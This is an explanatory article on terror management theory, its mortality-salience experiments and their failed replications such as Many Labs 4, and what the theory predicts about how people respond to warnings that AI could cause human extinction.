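# Terror management theory and public responses to warnings of human extinction from AI

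## What is terror management theory, and how is it tested?

Terror management theory is a social psychology theory about how people live with the knowledge that they will die. According to the theory, people control their fear of death by upholding a cultural worldview (the shared beliefs that give life order, meaning and standards of value) and their own worth within it. The American psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon published the theory in 1986. By 2015, they had counted more than 500 studies, in over 25 countries, that supported hypotheses drawn from it.

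Some researchers and campaigners tell the public that AI could kill everyone. Terror management theory now comes up in arguments about whether such warnings make people cautious, so that they support slowing, regulating or halting AI development, or make them defensive. Communicators who expect defensiveness reason that the warning reminds people of death, and that people thinking about death will deny the danger, rally round their nation or put their faith in technology. The theory's founders similarly applied laboratory findings to the news. In *Evidence for Terror Management Theory II*, Greenberg, Solomon and colleagues (1990) expected nationalism, religious extremism and prejudice to rise whenever events such as newspaper accounts of catastrophes brought death to mind. Their evidence, however, came from students who had done a short writing task, not from people reading the news.

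### From Becker to the 1986 theory

The founders of terror management theory took their main idea from the cultural anthropologist Ernest Becker, whose 1973 book *The Denial of Death* won a Pulitzer Prize. Becker argued that humans want to go on living, as other animals do, but also know that they will die, possibly at any moment and from a cause they cannot foresee. In his view, people could not function if they constantly faced this knowledge, so they live in a symbolic world where they matter and where some part of them will outlast their bodies.

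Most academics dismissed this as untestable speculation. *Death Denial* (Parry, 2015), a Chronicle of Higher Education profile of the three psychologists, describes why they disagreed. As graduate students at the University of Kansas, they had worked on self-esteem and prejudice, and Becker's ideas seemed to explain both. In his account, people want self-esteem because it assures them that they matter in a meaningful world, and they dislike people with other beliefs because those beliefs cast doubt on that world. When Solomon presented the idea at a conference of experimental social psychologists in 1984, at least half the audience walked out. The journal *American Psychologist* rejected their paper, and an editor told them that nobody would take their ideas seriously without evidence. They published the theory two years later as a chapter in an academic book and spent the following decades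 gathering evidence for it.

### Worldview, self-esteem and immortality

Many Americans believe that hard work pays and that their country gives everyone a fair chance. In terror management theory, such beliefs are part of a cultural worldview, which explains how the world works, gives people something to do, and provides standards for judging whether they are doing it well. Self-esteem, in the theory's sense, is the feeling of meeting those standards. *Tales from the Crypt* (Solomon, Greenberg and Pyszczynski, 1998) gives the examples of a farmer who grows large pumpkins and an athlete who wins an Olympic medal. The standards differ between places and change over the centuries. Medieval Christians counted excessive profit as a mortal sin, whereas wealth is now one of the main ways for an American to feel worthwhile.

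A worldview also offers the promise of immortality to those who live up to it. This may be literal, as when a churchgoer expects to go to heaven, or symbolic, the sense of living on through something that outlasts oneself, such as children, works or a nation. Greenberg told Parry that his body will die, but that he expects his writings, his influence on other people and two children who carry his name to remain. Kelley and Schmeichel (2015), in *Thinking about Death Reduces Delay Discounting*, list creative work and offspring among five routes to symbolic immortality, along with a feeling of connection to the wider universe, spiritual attainment and absorption in intense experience. The theory's founders have more recently added close relationships as a further protection against the fear of death.

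Solomon and colleagues trace self-esteem's ability to calm the fear of death to childhood. Small children depend wholly on their parents for safety, and they soon learn that good behavior brings affection and bad behavior brings its withdrawal, so being good comes to feel safe. As children grow up and discover that their parents are neither all-powerful nor immortal, they look for the same safety in the approval of their culture.

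This arrangement is vulnerable because nobody can prove a worldview true. People rely on others to agree with them, and they are unsettled just by knowing that someone believes something different. This leads to the theory's best-known prediction, that people who have just thought about death will need their worldview more and so judge its challengers more harshly and its supporters more warmly. Psychologists call this worldview defense.

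Solomon and colleagues summarize the whole research program in two hypotheses. If self-esteem protects people from anxiety, raising it should make them less anxious when something threatens them. If a worldview protects people from the fear of death, reminding them of death should make them hold that worldview more strongly.

To test the hypothesis about self-esteem, the theory's founders gave students what looked like a personal psychological report. Some received a flattering version and others a neutral one. The students then watched seven minutes of film, which for half of them included an autopsy and an electrocution. Among students with the neutral report, those who saw the death footage reported more anxiety than those who saw harmless footage. Students with the flattering report showed no such difference. A second experiment raised self-esteem with a rigged anagram test and measured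 the skin's electrical conductance while students waited for electric shocks. Its results also suggested that self-esteem protects against anxiety. Far more research has tested the hypothesis about death reminders, which is the one relevant to extinction warnings.

### The Tucson judges

Rosenblatt, Greenberg and colleagues (1989), in *Evidence For Terror Management Theory*, began with municipal court judges in Tucson, Arizona. One judge handed out packets of forms to 24 colleagues, and 22 returned them, 15 men and 7 women. The judges thought the study was about personality and bail decisions. All the packets contained filler questionnaires, and half also contained two open questions, which asked what would happen to the judge while dying and what emotions the thought of his or her own death aroused. Such a task produces what psychologists call mortality salience, the state of having been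 reminded of one's own death.

The judges then filled out a mood checklist and read a case file like those they saw at work. Police had charged a woman with prostitution. The prosecutor could not confirm the details she had given and opposed releasing her on her word alone. The judges had to set her bond, the sum she would pay to go free until the trial. The researchers chose prostitution because it is above all a moral offense.

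Judges who had written about death set an average bond of $455, compared with $50 among judges who had not. Parry gives $50 as the usual amount. The two groups gave similar answers on the mood checklist, so Rosenblatt and colleagues concluded that bad temper was unlikely to explain the higher bonds. That is reasonable, but with only 22 people, the checklist would have shown only a big difference in mood.

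Five experiments with students followed. In one, students who had written about death recommended a reward of $3,476 for a woman who had helped the police catch a mugger, while those who had not recommended $1,112, so writing about death did not simply make people harsher. In another, the control group answered questions about eating instead of receiving no questionnaire. The students who wrote about death still set higher bonds, $474 compared with $220.

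The theory's most specific prediction is that death reminders make people defend their own values, so only students who disapproved of prostitution should have become harsher. The second experiment fit this prediction. Writing about death raised the bond from $78 to $414 among disapproving students, but only from $118 to $146 among tolerant ones. In the fourth experiment, however, the bond also rose from $98 to $454 among tolerant students, almost as steeply as among disapproving ones. Rosenblatt and colleagues suggest that attitudes in that sample were somewhat more hostile to begin with. That may be right, but it leaves only one of the two experiments clearly supporting the prediction.

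### The essay experiment

Later researchers mostly replaced the bail decision with a more political task, modeled on an experiment by Greenberg and colleagues with 151 American students. Each student wrote about either death or food, then read an interview with someone who praised the American political system, criticized it, or called for its violent overthrow. On a liking scale from 3 to 27, students who had written about food gave all three speakers scores between 13.6 and 14.4. Students who had written about death gave the admirer 17.8 and the revolutionary 9.4. The milder critic scored 13.8 in both groups. It made no difference whether the speaker was introduced as a Nobel laureate from Harvard or as the president of the American Communist Party.

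Studies like these led to a standard procedure, which *Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) describes in detail.

1. Participants fill in some neutral personality questionnaires, which hide the purpose of the study.
2. A random half write briefly about the emotions that the thought of their own death arouses and about what will happen to them as they die. The others answer the same two questions about another subject, such as watching television or dental pain.
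3. Everyone spends a few minutes on a filler task, such as a dull questionnaire or a short story with questions.
4. Everyone reads an essay that attacks or praises their country and rates its author, for instance on how likable he or she is, on seven-point scales.

The researcher then compares the average ratings. If the people who wrote about death rate the critic of their country more harshly, or the admirer more favorably, that counts as worldview defense. Dental pain is a good comparison because it is unpleasant and a little frightening but not fatal, so general discomfort is a less likely explanation for a difference between death and dental pain than for one between death and television. Treger and colleagues tried to extend this procedure in five studies but did not find the basic effect, and other researchers have also failed to find it.

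### Why the filler task matters

The few minutes of filler became a central part of the theory after two embarrassments for the theory, which Parry recounts. Pyszczynski found a lump on his neck, and a doctor warned him that it might be lymphoma. He looked for the best cancer specialist, and did not find himself clinging to his culture or wondering about his worth. (The lump was a harmless cyst.) At about the same time, a German psychologist, Randolph Ochsmann, could not reproduce the early results. He had used much more dramatic reminders of death, and when he switched to the milder ones, the effects appeared.

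The theory's founders concluded that people deal with death in two ways, depending on whether they are consciously thinking about it. Proximal defenses respond directly to conscious thoughts of death. People push the thoughts away, tell themselves that the danger does not apply to them, or do something to reduce it. Distal defenses respond indirectly to death thoughts outside awareness, and have no logical connection with staying alive. The main example is worldview defense, such as when Americans dislike someone who criticizes the United States.

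According to the theory, the two defenses occur in a fixed order. Someone who has just written about dying first suppresses thoughts of death. After a delay, which Treger and colleagues put at two to six minutes, the suppression weakens and the thoughts return to the edge of awareness. *Salience, Mortality*, an encyclopedia entry on the research, places the defense of worldview and self-esteem at this later point. An experimenter who asks for ratings while people are still suppressing the thoughts may find no effect, which is why studies use a filler task to create a delay. Rosenblatt and colleagues did not control the timing in their first three experiments and planned no filler task for the judges, but the mood checklist happened to come between the death questions and the case file.

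Critics have long complained that terror management theory can accommodate any result after the fact, and a skeptic may think it too convenient that Ochsmann's failure to replicate led to a new piece of theory. The founders do have some independent support for the distinction. When experimenters flash death-related words on a screen for 28 milliseconds, too briefly for anyone to notice, there is no conscious thought to suppress, so worldview defense should appear without delay. *Terror Management Theory and the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Pyszczynski, Lockett and colleagues, 2021) reports that it does. Researchers still dispute how much the delay matters in the ordinary writing experiment.

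The same article describes what the two defenses might look like outside the laboratory. Early in the pandemic, some people took their minds off the virus by drinking more or watching television for hours. Some insisted that it was no worse than flu. Many more washed their hands, wore masks and kept their distance; in surveys, 92 percent of people had followed the official guidelines at least to some extent. All of these are proximal defenses, so the term covers both denial and sensible precaution. As an example of distal defenses, Pyszczynski and colleagues point to political polarization, with liberals and conservatives each more attached to their own account of the crisis. This is an interpretation, since partisan news coverage would also have driven the two sides apart, even if no one was managing a fear of death.

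### Word puzzles as a measure

Researchers cannot ask people about thoughts that are outside their awareness, so they use word puzzles. Participants fill in the missing letters in a list of words with whatever comes to mind first. Most of the words are neutral, but a few have two common solutions, one of them related to death. COFF_ _ can become "coffee" or "coffin", and SK_ _L can become "skill" or "skull". Researchers count the death-related solutions and treat the total as a measure of death-thought accessibility, or how readily death-related words come to mind.

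One person's score reveals very little, since someone who has skipped breakfast may write "coffee" rather than "coffin" simply out of hunger. The measure is useful for comparing the averages of groups that differ only in what the experimenter did to them, and such comparisons can test several links in the theory. Scores should be low immediately after the writing task, while people suppress thoughts of death, and higher after the filler task. They should fall again once people have had a chance to defend their worldview, and Pyszczynski and colleagues cite research in which they do. If self-esteem keeps thoughts of death away, an attack on self-esteem should also raise scores. *Evidence for the DTA Hypothesis II*, a University of Alberta thesis, presents experiments in support of that claim. The puzzles don't measure fear, since a person can think of death-related words readily and still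 feel calm.

### How large is an effect?

Experiments in this field measure dollars, liking scores and completed puzzles, and a reader needs a common yardstick to compare them. The usual one is the effect size *d*, the difference between two group averages in units of standard deviation. (The standard deviation describes how widely individuals in a group spread around their average. A close relative, *g*, includes a small correction for small samples.)

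An experiment by Kelley and Schmeichel gives a convenient example. They asked 118 students to write about death or dental pain and then to choose between $50 now and a larger sum in three months. They left out the delay on purpose, because they wanted to see the immediate response. Students who had written about dental pain wanted an average of 46 percent extra before they would wait, or 0.46 as a proportion. Students who had written about death wanted only 0.33. The difference is 0.13. The standard deviations were 0.26 and 0.28, so about 0.27 on average, and

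*d* = 0.13 / 0.27 ≈ 0.48.

The paper gives 0.49, which differs only because of rounding. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. With a *d* of 0.48, the groups still mostly overlap. If one student were picked at random from each group, the one who had written about dental pain would be less patient about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

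Effect sizes estimated from small samples are imprecise. Kelley and Schmeichel report a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.44 to 0.53, which is far too narrow for 118 people and must be an error. The standard formula gives roughly 0.1 to 0.85.

Rosenblatt and colleagues reported no standard deviations for the Tucson judges, but the same arithmetic works from their test statistic, F(1, 20) = 4.70. Assuming eleven judges in each group, *d* is about 0.92, with an interval from just above zero to about 1.8, so the effect could have been very large or close to nothing. The implied standard deviation is around $440, which is surprisingly large given that one group averaged only $50 and no bond can be less than zero. Nearly all of that spread must have come from the judges who wrote about death, at least one of whom must have set a bond of more than $1,000. A few very high bonds probably produced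 much of the difference between the groups, so the ninefold gap in averages doesn't mean that each of the eleven judges became nine times as strict.

The fourth experiment, with 83 students, has the opposite problem. The *d* calculated from its figures is about 2.4, larger than the difference in height between men and women. That is a very large effect to expect from writing two short answers about dying.

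## What does the theory predict about warnings that AI could end humanity?

The judges and students in these experiments wrote about their own deaths because a researcher asked them to. A headline such as "AI could kill everyone" also reminds readers of death, but it includes a claim about the world and usually comes with a call for action. Terror management theory doesn't specifically cover such messages, so any prediction has to come from applying its general account of proximal and distal defenses to individual readers.

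### While the reader is thinking about death

The derivation assumes that the headline makes the reader think of her own death. "Everyone" includes her, but she might picture a film about robots instead, and then the theory makes no specific prediction. She doesn't have to believe the headline for the theory to apply, though. Pyszczynski and colleagues argue that the fear of death shaped even the attitudes of people who thought the dangers of COVID-19 were vastly exaggerated.

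If a warning about AI makes a reader think of dying, she may push the thought away. *Death anxiety in the time of COVID-19* (Menzies and Menzies, 2020) gives the example of someone who turns off a news report about the death toll. A reader of the AI warning could similarly scroll on to the next story.

A reader may also deny the risk. During the pandemic, some people said that the virus killed only the old and the already ill, or that hospitals inflated the number of deaths to get more funding. Menzies and Menzies describe a person who reasons that he is not in a high-risk group and will probably be fine. A warning of human extinction leaves no low-risk group to belong to, but the reader can still decide that the claim is false or that the danger is too far off to arrive in her lifetime. *A dual-process model of defense against conscious and unconscious death-related thoughts* (1999), by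 the theory's founders, describes the second response, in which people push the problem of death into the distant future.

The reader may have good reasons to doubt the headline, perhaps after following the subject for years, so her disbelief isn't necessarily a defense. The theory predicts only that thinking about death makes her more dismissive than she would otherwise be, and nobody could tell that from her reaction alone.

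Finally, the reader may do something about the danger. The pandemic is a poor guide here because people could protect themselves by washing their hands and staying at home, whereas no private precaution protects anyone from extinction. She can sign a petition, write to her representative or vote for a candidate who wants to regulate AI, but none of this helps unless many others do the same. According to Pyszczynski and colleagues, a defense against conscious thoughts of death has to convince the person using it that death is many years away. If the reader thinks that regulation would work, supporting it meets this condition, and the warning should make her more cautious. If she thinks that nobody can stop the technology, only denial and distraction remain. The terror management health model, which applies the theory to health behavior, also distinguishes between protective action and avoidance.

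### After the thought has faded

The reader puts down her phone and answers some emails. According to the theory, thoughts of death now remain at the edge of her awareness, and the distal defenses take over. *A dual-process model* adds that these defenses grow stronger as the thoughts get closer to consciousness, until she becomes aware of them and the proximal defenses start again.

The theory predicts that during this period the reader of a warning will defend whatever she already values, which need not be her nation or technology. The table gives the prediction for four kinds of reader.

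| Reader | What the reader already values | Predicted change | Likely effect on support for precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalist | The country's strength and standing | Warmer toward patriots, colder toward critics and foreign rivals | Falls if a slowdown looks like losing a race; rises if AI looks like a foreign threat |
| Techno-optimist | Scientific and technological progress | More faith in progress, less patience with those who doubt it | Falls |
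| Religious believer | God's plan and the promise of an afterlife | Stronger faith | Rises if building such machines looks like playing God; changes little if the future is in God's hands |
| Environmentalist | Protection of the living world from reckless industry | Stronger commitment to that cause | Rises |

The third column follows from the theory alone, but the last column also depends on an assumption about what each worldview implies for AI policy. An environmentalist who expects AI to solve climate change, for example, belongs with the techno-optimists. Many people have no settled view of AI, and the headline might harden their opinions about immigration or crime without affecting what they think of AI.

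Several experiments support the idea that the direction of the response depends on the person's values. In *Terror management and tolerance* (1992), liberal and conservative participants thought about either death or a neutral topic and then rated one liberal and one conservative. Thinking about death made conservatives dislike the liberal more, but it made liberals dislike the conservative less. The researchers had predicted the liberals' response because liberals prize tolerance. In a second study, they reminded participants of the value of tolerance before asking them to judge a critic of the United States, and the usual hostility to the critic did not appear.

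The same reminder of death can also push policy views in directions most Americans would consider opposite. *Existential Threat Fuels Worldview Defense, but not after Priming Autonomy Orientation* reports that 156 people were more willing to defend American interests abroad by military means after thinking about death than after thinking about pain. In the next study, death reminders raised support for a more welcoming immigration policy among 205 people from a population that a pilot survey had found to be keenly aware of tolerance as a cultural value. Both samples are modest, and other researchers have failed to find even the basic effect, so these studies are more useful as illustrations of the theory than as evidence of how a newspaper reader will react.

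People hold many values, and the effect of a reminder of death seems to depend on which one they have in mind. *Focus theory of normative conduct and terror management theory* describes four experiments on this. One again asked participants to set bond for a prostitute. A reminder of death led them to set a harsher bond if they had been prompted to think about security, but thinking about benevolence counteracted the effect. In another, a reminder of death made people more pacifist if they had just been thinking about pacifism. If that is right, the text around the headline could change how readers respond to it. A nationalist who reads about extinction in an article on the race with China has national strength in mind, but he may think mainly about his grandchildren if the article is about the world they will inherit.

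A threat to all of humanity may also change whom people see as part of their group. McCabe and Erdem (2021), in *The influence of mortality reminders on cultural in‐group versus out‐group takeaway food*, cite earlier studies in which thinking about climate change as a danger to everyone shifted people's responses to death reminders toward cooperation and peace. Extinction by AI would also threaten everyone, but many people see AI as a contest between countries too, and the theory doesn't predict which view will shape their response.

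The theory therefore predicts backlash from some readers and stronger support from others. Campaigners who advise against talking about extinction are thinking of readers such as nationalists and techno-optimists. But precaution is part of the worldview that environmentalists defend, and even more so for people who already campaign against AI, so a warning should strengthen their commitment to it. Pyszczynski and colleagues interpret the protests after the police killing of George Floyd in 2020 in a similar way. They argue that the pandemic had brought death closer to mind, and that many people committed themselves to the cause partly to feel that they were doing something of value. However, anger at the killing is enough to explain much of this involvement.

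When an audience is mixed, the average response can hide the effect of such warnings. If support for regulating AI rises by 0.3 points on a seven-point scale among 60 percent of readers and falls by 0.3 among the other 40 percent, the average rises by 0.18 − 0.12 = 0.06. Most studies would report this as no effect, even though every reader's support changed and the two groups are 0.6 points further apart.

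### From the writing task to the news

McCabe and Erdem's experiment shows how researchers typically separate the reminder of death from the judgment they measure. In July 2020 they had about 500 Americans write about either death or social exclusion. After about three minutes of filler questions, participants rated the safety of American, Chinese and Italian takeaway food. Writing about death slightly raised the ratings of American food (*d* = 0.19) but did not change those of the other two. Researchers choose an unrelated subject like takeaway food because writing about death gives participants no new information about it, so any difference in ratings must come from the state of mind that the writing produced.

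An extinction warning both reminds people of death and is the message they are judging. A reader who supports regulation more strongly after seeing the headline may be managing her fear of death, or she may have learned of a danger and concluded that it should be regulated. If her support falls, she may simply have found the claim far-fetched or distrusted whoever made it. Das and colleagues came closer to this situation in *How terrorism news reports increase prejudice against outgroups* (2009), where the news itself served as the reminder of death. One of their studies used the murder of the Dutch filmmaker Theo van Gogh by an Islamic extremist in November 2004 and measured prejudice against Arabs and Europeans. This is more realistic than a writing task, but a report of such a murder may also affect how people see Arabs for reasons unrelated to their own mortality. A study of AI headlines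 would have the same problem. A useful comparison group might read an equally alarming warning that doesn't involve death, for instance that AI could put everyone out of work.

The overlap also disrupts the timing that the theory predicts. Worldview defense should appear only after death has left conscious thought. But if a pollster asks the reader about the danger from AI an hour later, the question will probably remind her of the headline and of death, returning her to the stage of suppression, denial and action. On a strict reading, then, the predictions in the table fit opinions on other subjects better than opinions on AI extinction. An extinction warning also differs from the laboratory task because it threatens the children, works and nations through which people hope to live on.

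A separate difficulty is that warnings about AI are repeated. Sætrevik and Sjåstad (2022), in *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures*, describe a laboratory session that took about 25 minutes, including two or three minutes of writing about death. Someone who follows AI news may see warnings every week for years. Menzies and Menzies made the same point about the pandemic, when death tolls and face masks reminded people of death almost constantly, and they acknowledged that nobody knew the long-term effects of such reminders.

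Repeated warnings could keep people defensive or make them less afraid of death. Pyszczynski and colleagues think that many people had death at the edge of awareness much of the time during the pandemic, which would keep the distal defenses running for months. But Menzies and Menzies, writing as clinicians, report that the most effective treatments for the fear of death center on gradual, repeated exposure to it. Patients visit cemeteries, read obituaries or write their own eulogies. A stream of headlines also exposes people to death repeatedly, but without the care of therapy, and it may leave them bored rather than calm or defensive.

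Months of argument can also change what a worldview contains. If AI comes to divide liberals and conservatives as the virus did, support for or opposition to precaution will become a sign of which political side someone is on, and a reader who started with no opinion may have one to defend within a year.

### Can any result count against the theory?

An obvious objection to the table is that the theory can account for any response. It predicts that the nationalist will turn against regulation and the environmentalist will turn in favor, and if the believer doesn't change at all, perhaps she was still suppressing the thought of death when asked. The founders' account of the pandemic is just as broad, since it covers both the cautious and the deniers.

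Sætrevik and Sjåstad attribute to two papers the criticism that terror management theory cannot be refuted. In the first, Martin and van den Bos (2014) object to explaining every response to threat by a single motive. The second, by Fiedler and colleagues (2012), is about behavioral science in general. *The Long Way From α-Error Control to Validity Proper* warns that researchers who test only their favorite hypothesis can make serious theoretical mistakes that no amount of statistical rigor will correct. Its main example is Peter Wason's 1960 experiment, in which he told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Many guessed that the rule was even numbers rising by two, proposed sets such as 8, 10, 12, heard that these fit, and announced the wrong answer. The rule was any three numbers in ascending order. A researcher who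 finds that death reminders make nationalists more nationalist may be in the same position if any upsetting thought makes people cling to their convictions.

Defenders of the theory can reply that it may reasonably predict opposite reactions from different people, as long as researchers can tell in advance who should react which way. Researchers can do this by measuring people's worldviews some weeks before the experiment and writing down how each group should react. The prediction fails if everyone then reacts in the same direction, or if people's reactions are unrelated to their earlier answers.

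*Conservative shift among liberals and conservatives* contrasts two predictions about how people respond to threat. Terror management theory predicts that liberals and conservatives will each exaggerate their own politics, while a rival theory from the psychologist John Jost and his colleagues predicts that both will become more conservative. Pyszczynski and colleagues cite a review that found evidence for both patterns, somewhat stronger for the first. They don't treat the second pattern as evidence against terror management theory, and critics complain about this kind of latitude.

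Before running their experiments, Schindler, Reinhardt and Reinhard (2021), in *Defending one's worldview under mortality salience*, confirmed that their essays supported or opposed the worldview of students at a German university. They then ran three experiments, with 131, 276 and 1,356 participants. None produced the effect predicted by the worldview defense hypothesis, which shows that the hypothesis can fail a test. The combined difference was a statistically nonsignificant 0.09 standard deviations.

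Supporters of the theory may not accept such a failure. In earlier research, death reminders affected attitudes to animals regardless of how important people considered animal rights. *To Protect or to Kill?* argues that this was a poor measure of the relevant worldview and proposes measuring how much a person's self-worth depends on protecting the environment. With that measure, values did make a difference. It may well be the better measure, and the result supports the environmentalist's row in the table. But a researcher who can change the measure after each disappointing result will eventually find one that works, so researchers have to choose the measure before collecting the data. *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?* (Schindler et al., 2022), a review of research on values brought to mind by the situation, calls for large preregistered experiments and a more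 specific theory of when such effects occur.

For extinction warnings, researchers therefore need to ask people beforehand what their values imply about AI. The table's row for religious believers now allows two different outcomes, so it can't be tested until researchers find out whether the believers they are studying think that building such machines offends God.

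## Do the effects of death reminders appear when the experiments are repeated?

The predictions about nationalists, techno-optimists and environmentalists all depend on the claim that a reminder of death makes people defend their worldview. The early experiments supported this claim, and some found very large effects among a few dozen students. Since 2016, psychologists have repeated the basic experiment with much larger samples, and most have found no effect or one too small to distinguish from zero.

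### Many Labs 4

The largest of these attempts began as a test of whether replications fail because the replicators lack the expertise to run the experiment properly, as defenders of well-known findings often suggest. Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, who described the project in December 2019, planned to have many laboratories repeat the same experiment, some with help from the original researchers and some without. They needed a finding that would probably replicate but might depend on practical knowledge that outsiders lack. They chose one from terror management theory, so they evidently expected the effect to appear.

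Researchers chose to repeat the first experiment in *Role of consciousness and accessibility of death-related thoughts in mortality salience effects*, which Greenberg, Pyszczynski, Solomon and two colleagues published in 1994. Americans wrote about either their own death or watching television, then read a pro-American essay and an anti-American essay and judged the writer of each. Those who had written about death preferred the pro-American writer more strongly than those who had written about television.

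Klein and colleagues recruited 21 laboratories in the United States. A random half, the "in-house" laboratories, learned which experiment to repeat but had to design their own versions from the published description, without asking experts for advice. The "author-advised" laboratories followed a common procedure that the project's leaders had developed in long exchanges with several of the original authors. Participating laboratories also had to film a rehearsal with a mock participant.

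In *When American college students contemplate their eventual death, how pro-US are they?*, Howard, Alvarez and colleagues describe one of the in-house versions. Ninety-eight students at Ithaca College took part for course credit. After writing about death or television, they read two essays, each supposedly by a foreigner. One praised the freedom and safety of the United States, and the other criticized its income inequality and the self-centeredness of its people. The students rated how likable, intelligent and knowledgeable each author seemed. The researchers combined the ratings into an index that rose with approval of the pro-American author and fell with approval of the critic.

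The index was almost identical in the two groups (*p* = 0.947). Students who had written about death rated both authors somewhat more favorably than the other group did, and students overall preferred the critic. If the students did not see the pro-American essay as expressing their own worldview, the theory gives little reason to expect them to defend it.

The project as a whole also failed to find the effect, with or without the original authors' advice. Klein and colleagues called this in many respects "the worst possible outcome" because, having found no effect, they could not tell whether expert advice makes an effect easier to find. They said the result raised doubts about the robustness of the original finding, though they did not conclude that it was false, and that the field now needed a convincing demonstration of the basic effect.

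*Many Labs 4* exists in two versions. The first (Klein, Cook and colleagues, 2019) reported on 21 laboratories and 2,220 people, and the published version (Klein, Cook and colleagues, 2022) reported on 17 laboratories and 1,550 people. *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science* (Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, 2023) explains the difference. Some in-house laboratories had begun collecting data before the project's leaders registered their analysis plan on February 15, 2017. The published version excludes all the data collected before that date, which came from 566 people. It also excludes laboratories with fewer than 60 participants, which removed a little over a hundred more people. Hoogeveen and colleagues call the first exclusion wasteful because the leaders had not looked at the early data when they wrote their plan. That seems right, although the effect was missing with or without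 those 566 people.

According to Hoogeveen and colleagues, the published article gives an overall effect of *g* = 0.07, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17. The interval's width also suggests that this figure comes from the published version, since the standard formula gives a margin of about 0.10 on either side for that version's 1,550 people and about 0.08 for the first version's 2,220. The nearest equivalent for the first version is Hoogeveen and colleagues' own estimate of 0.01, from 2,211 people.

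### The dispute over which laboratories to count

Chatard, Hirschberger and Pyszczynski replied to the first version in February 2020 with *A word of caution about Many Labs 4*. Klein and colleagues had preregistered the project, meaning they had recorded their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. Chatard and colleagues argued that the plan required at least 40 people in each condition, or 80 per laboratory, and that the first version included laboratories with fewer. When they analyzed only the laboratories that met this requirement, they found a significant effect in the direction the theory predicts.

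Chatard and colleagues were right that Klein and colleagues had not followed their plan, but the plan set the minimum at 60 participants per laboratory. Klein and colleagues ignored this minimum in the first version but applied it in the published one. Eighty was the target for each laboratory, and Hoogeveen and colleagues point out that the plan never mentions it as a reason for exclusion. There is also little statistical reason to drop small laboratories, since any sensible average already gives them less weight. The main analyses by Chatard and colleagues also left out every in-house laboratory, leaving only seven of the 21.

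The original authors had also advised that the effect might appear only among white participants born in the United States, or only among those who also identified strongly with being American. In the author-advised laboratories, only 34 percent of participants met all these conditions. The project's sample can therefore range from just over 200 people to more than 2,000, depending on which laboratories and participants a researcher counts.

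In a short post titled *Preprint*, Haaf recalls a heated debate about these rules and describes the reanalysis that followed as an attempt at conciliation. *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* (Haaf, Hoogeveen and colleagues, 2020) reanalyzed the data under all the rules that either side had proposed. Hoogeveen and colleagues later extended this work to 45 selections of laboratories and participants.

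For each selection, Hoogeveen and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A Bayes factor of 10 in favor of no effect means the data are ten times as probable if death reminders do nothing as they are if death reminders have roughly the expected effect. They expected a small to medium effect, around 0.4. Unlike an ordinary significance test, this method can distinguish evidence of no effect from data too sparse to show anything. The table gives their results for five selections.

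| Selection | Laboratories | People | Estimated effect (95% interval) | Bayes factor in favor of no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klein and colleagues, published version | 17 | 1,544 | 0.02 (−0.12 to 0.16) | 5.4 |
| Chatard and colleagues, all participants | 7 | 699 | 0.08 (−0.12 to 0.28) | 2.2 |
| Chatard and colleagues, only white, US-born participants with a strong American identity | 7 | 225 | 0.18 (−0.12 to 0.49) | 0.8 |
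| Hoogeveen and colleagues, all participants | 21 | 2,211 | 0.01 (−0.11 to 0.12) | 10.3 |
| Hoogeveen and colleagues, only white, US-born participants with a strong American identity | 9 | 272 | 0.05 (−0.22 to 0.32) | 2.8 |

The first estimate is lower than the published 0.07 mainly because Hoogeveen and colleagues used a model that pulls unusual laboratories' results toward the average. When they used a more conventional meta-analysis on the same data, they got 0.06.

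The selections that Chatard and colleagues preferred give larger estimates, and the estimate rises as the sample is narrowed toward the people who should, in theory, show the effect. But Bayes factors of 0.8 and 2.2 are close to 1, the value at which the data favor neither hypothesis. The pattern is also fragile. The third and fifth rows both contain only author-advised laboratories, because in-house laboratories never asked how strongly people identified with America. The two rows differ only by two small laboratories with 47 participants in total, yet including those participants lowers the estimate from 0.18 to 0.05.

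Of the 45 analyses, 43 gave evidence against an effect, with Bayes factors between 1.3 and 17. The other two favored an effect, but only by factors of about 1.5 and 1.7. The analyses reuse the same participants, so they are not independent, and the evidence is less one-sided than the count suggests. More usefully, the results did not seem to vary between laboratories more than chance would produce. If the effect existed only where researchers ran the experiment well, some laboratories should have found it while others did not.

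The Bayes factors also depend on the effect size the researchers expected. When Hoogeveen and colleagues halved the expected effect, the evidence against an effect in the full sample fell from about 10:1 to about 5:1. The project's results therefore make an effect of 0.4 very unlikely but do not rule out one of 0.05 or 0.1.

### Choosing essays that participants disagree with

The Ithaca students' preference for the critic points to a weakness in many of these experiments. Researchers rarely check whether their participants hold the worldview that the essay attacks. Schindler, Reinhardt and Reinhard designed their three German experiments to address this and other complaints about earlier replications. They tested the essays on students beforehand. They also preregistered the first two experiments, ran them in a laboratory and put a distraction task after the writing task.

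In the first experiment, each participant read both a supportive and an opposing essay, and in the second, each read only one. In both, the researchers asked how credible the author seemed. Terror management theory predicts that death reminders make the opposing author seem less credible and the supportive author more so. The third experiment, by far the largest, used only an opposing essay and the five questions that terror management researchers traditionally ask about its author. It was part of a registered report, in which a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect the data. None of the three experiments showed a significant effect, and in the third, Bayesian analyses favored the hypothesis of no effect.

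The combined effect of 0.09 had a *p* of 0.058, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The implied interval runs from almost exactly zero to about 0.18. This is very close to the published result of Many Labs 4. A rough average of the two estimates, weighted by their precision, is 0.08, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.15, so there may be a real effect in the predicted direction.

An effect of 0.08 would be tiny, however. If one person were chosen at random from those who had written about death and another from those who had not, the first would be more defensive only about 52 percent of the time. A researcher would need almost 5,000 participants to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. If extinction warnings produce worldview defense on this scale, campaigners would not notice it.

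### Five studies that were not meant as replications

Treger and colleagues came to this question by accident. They designed each of their five studies to add something new to the standard experiment, such as a test of whether the need to belong explains worldview defense. The final samples totaled 897 people, all living in the United States. For the first four studies, they recruited almost entirely through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments.

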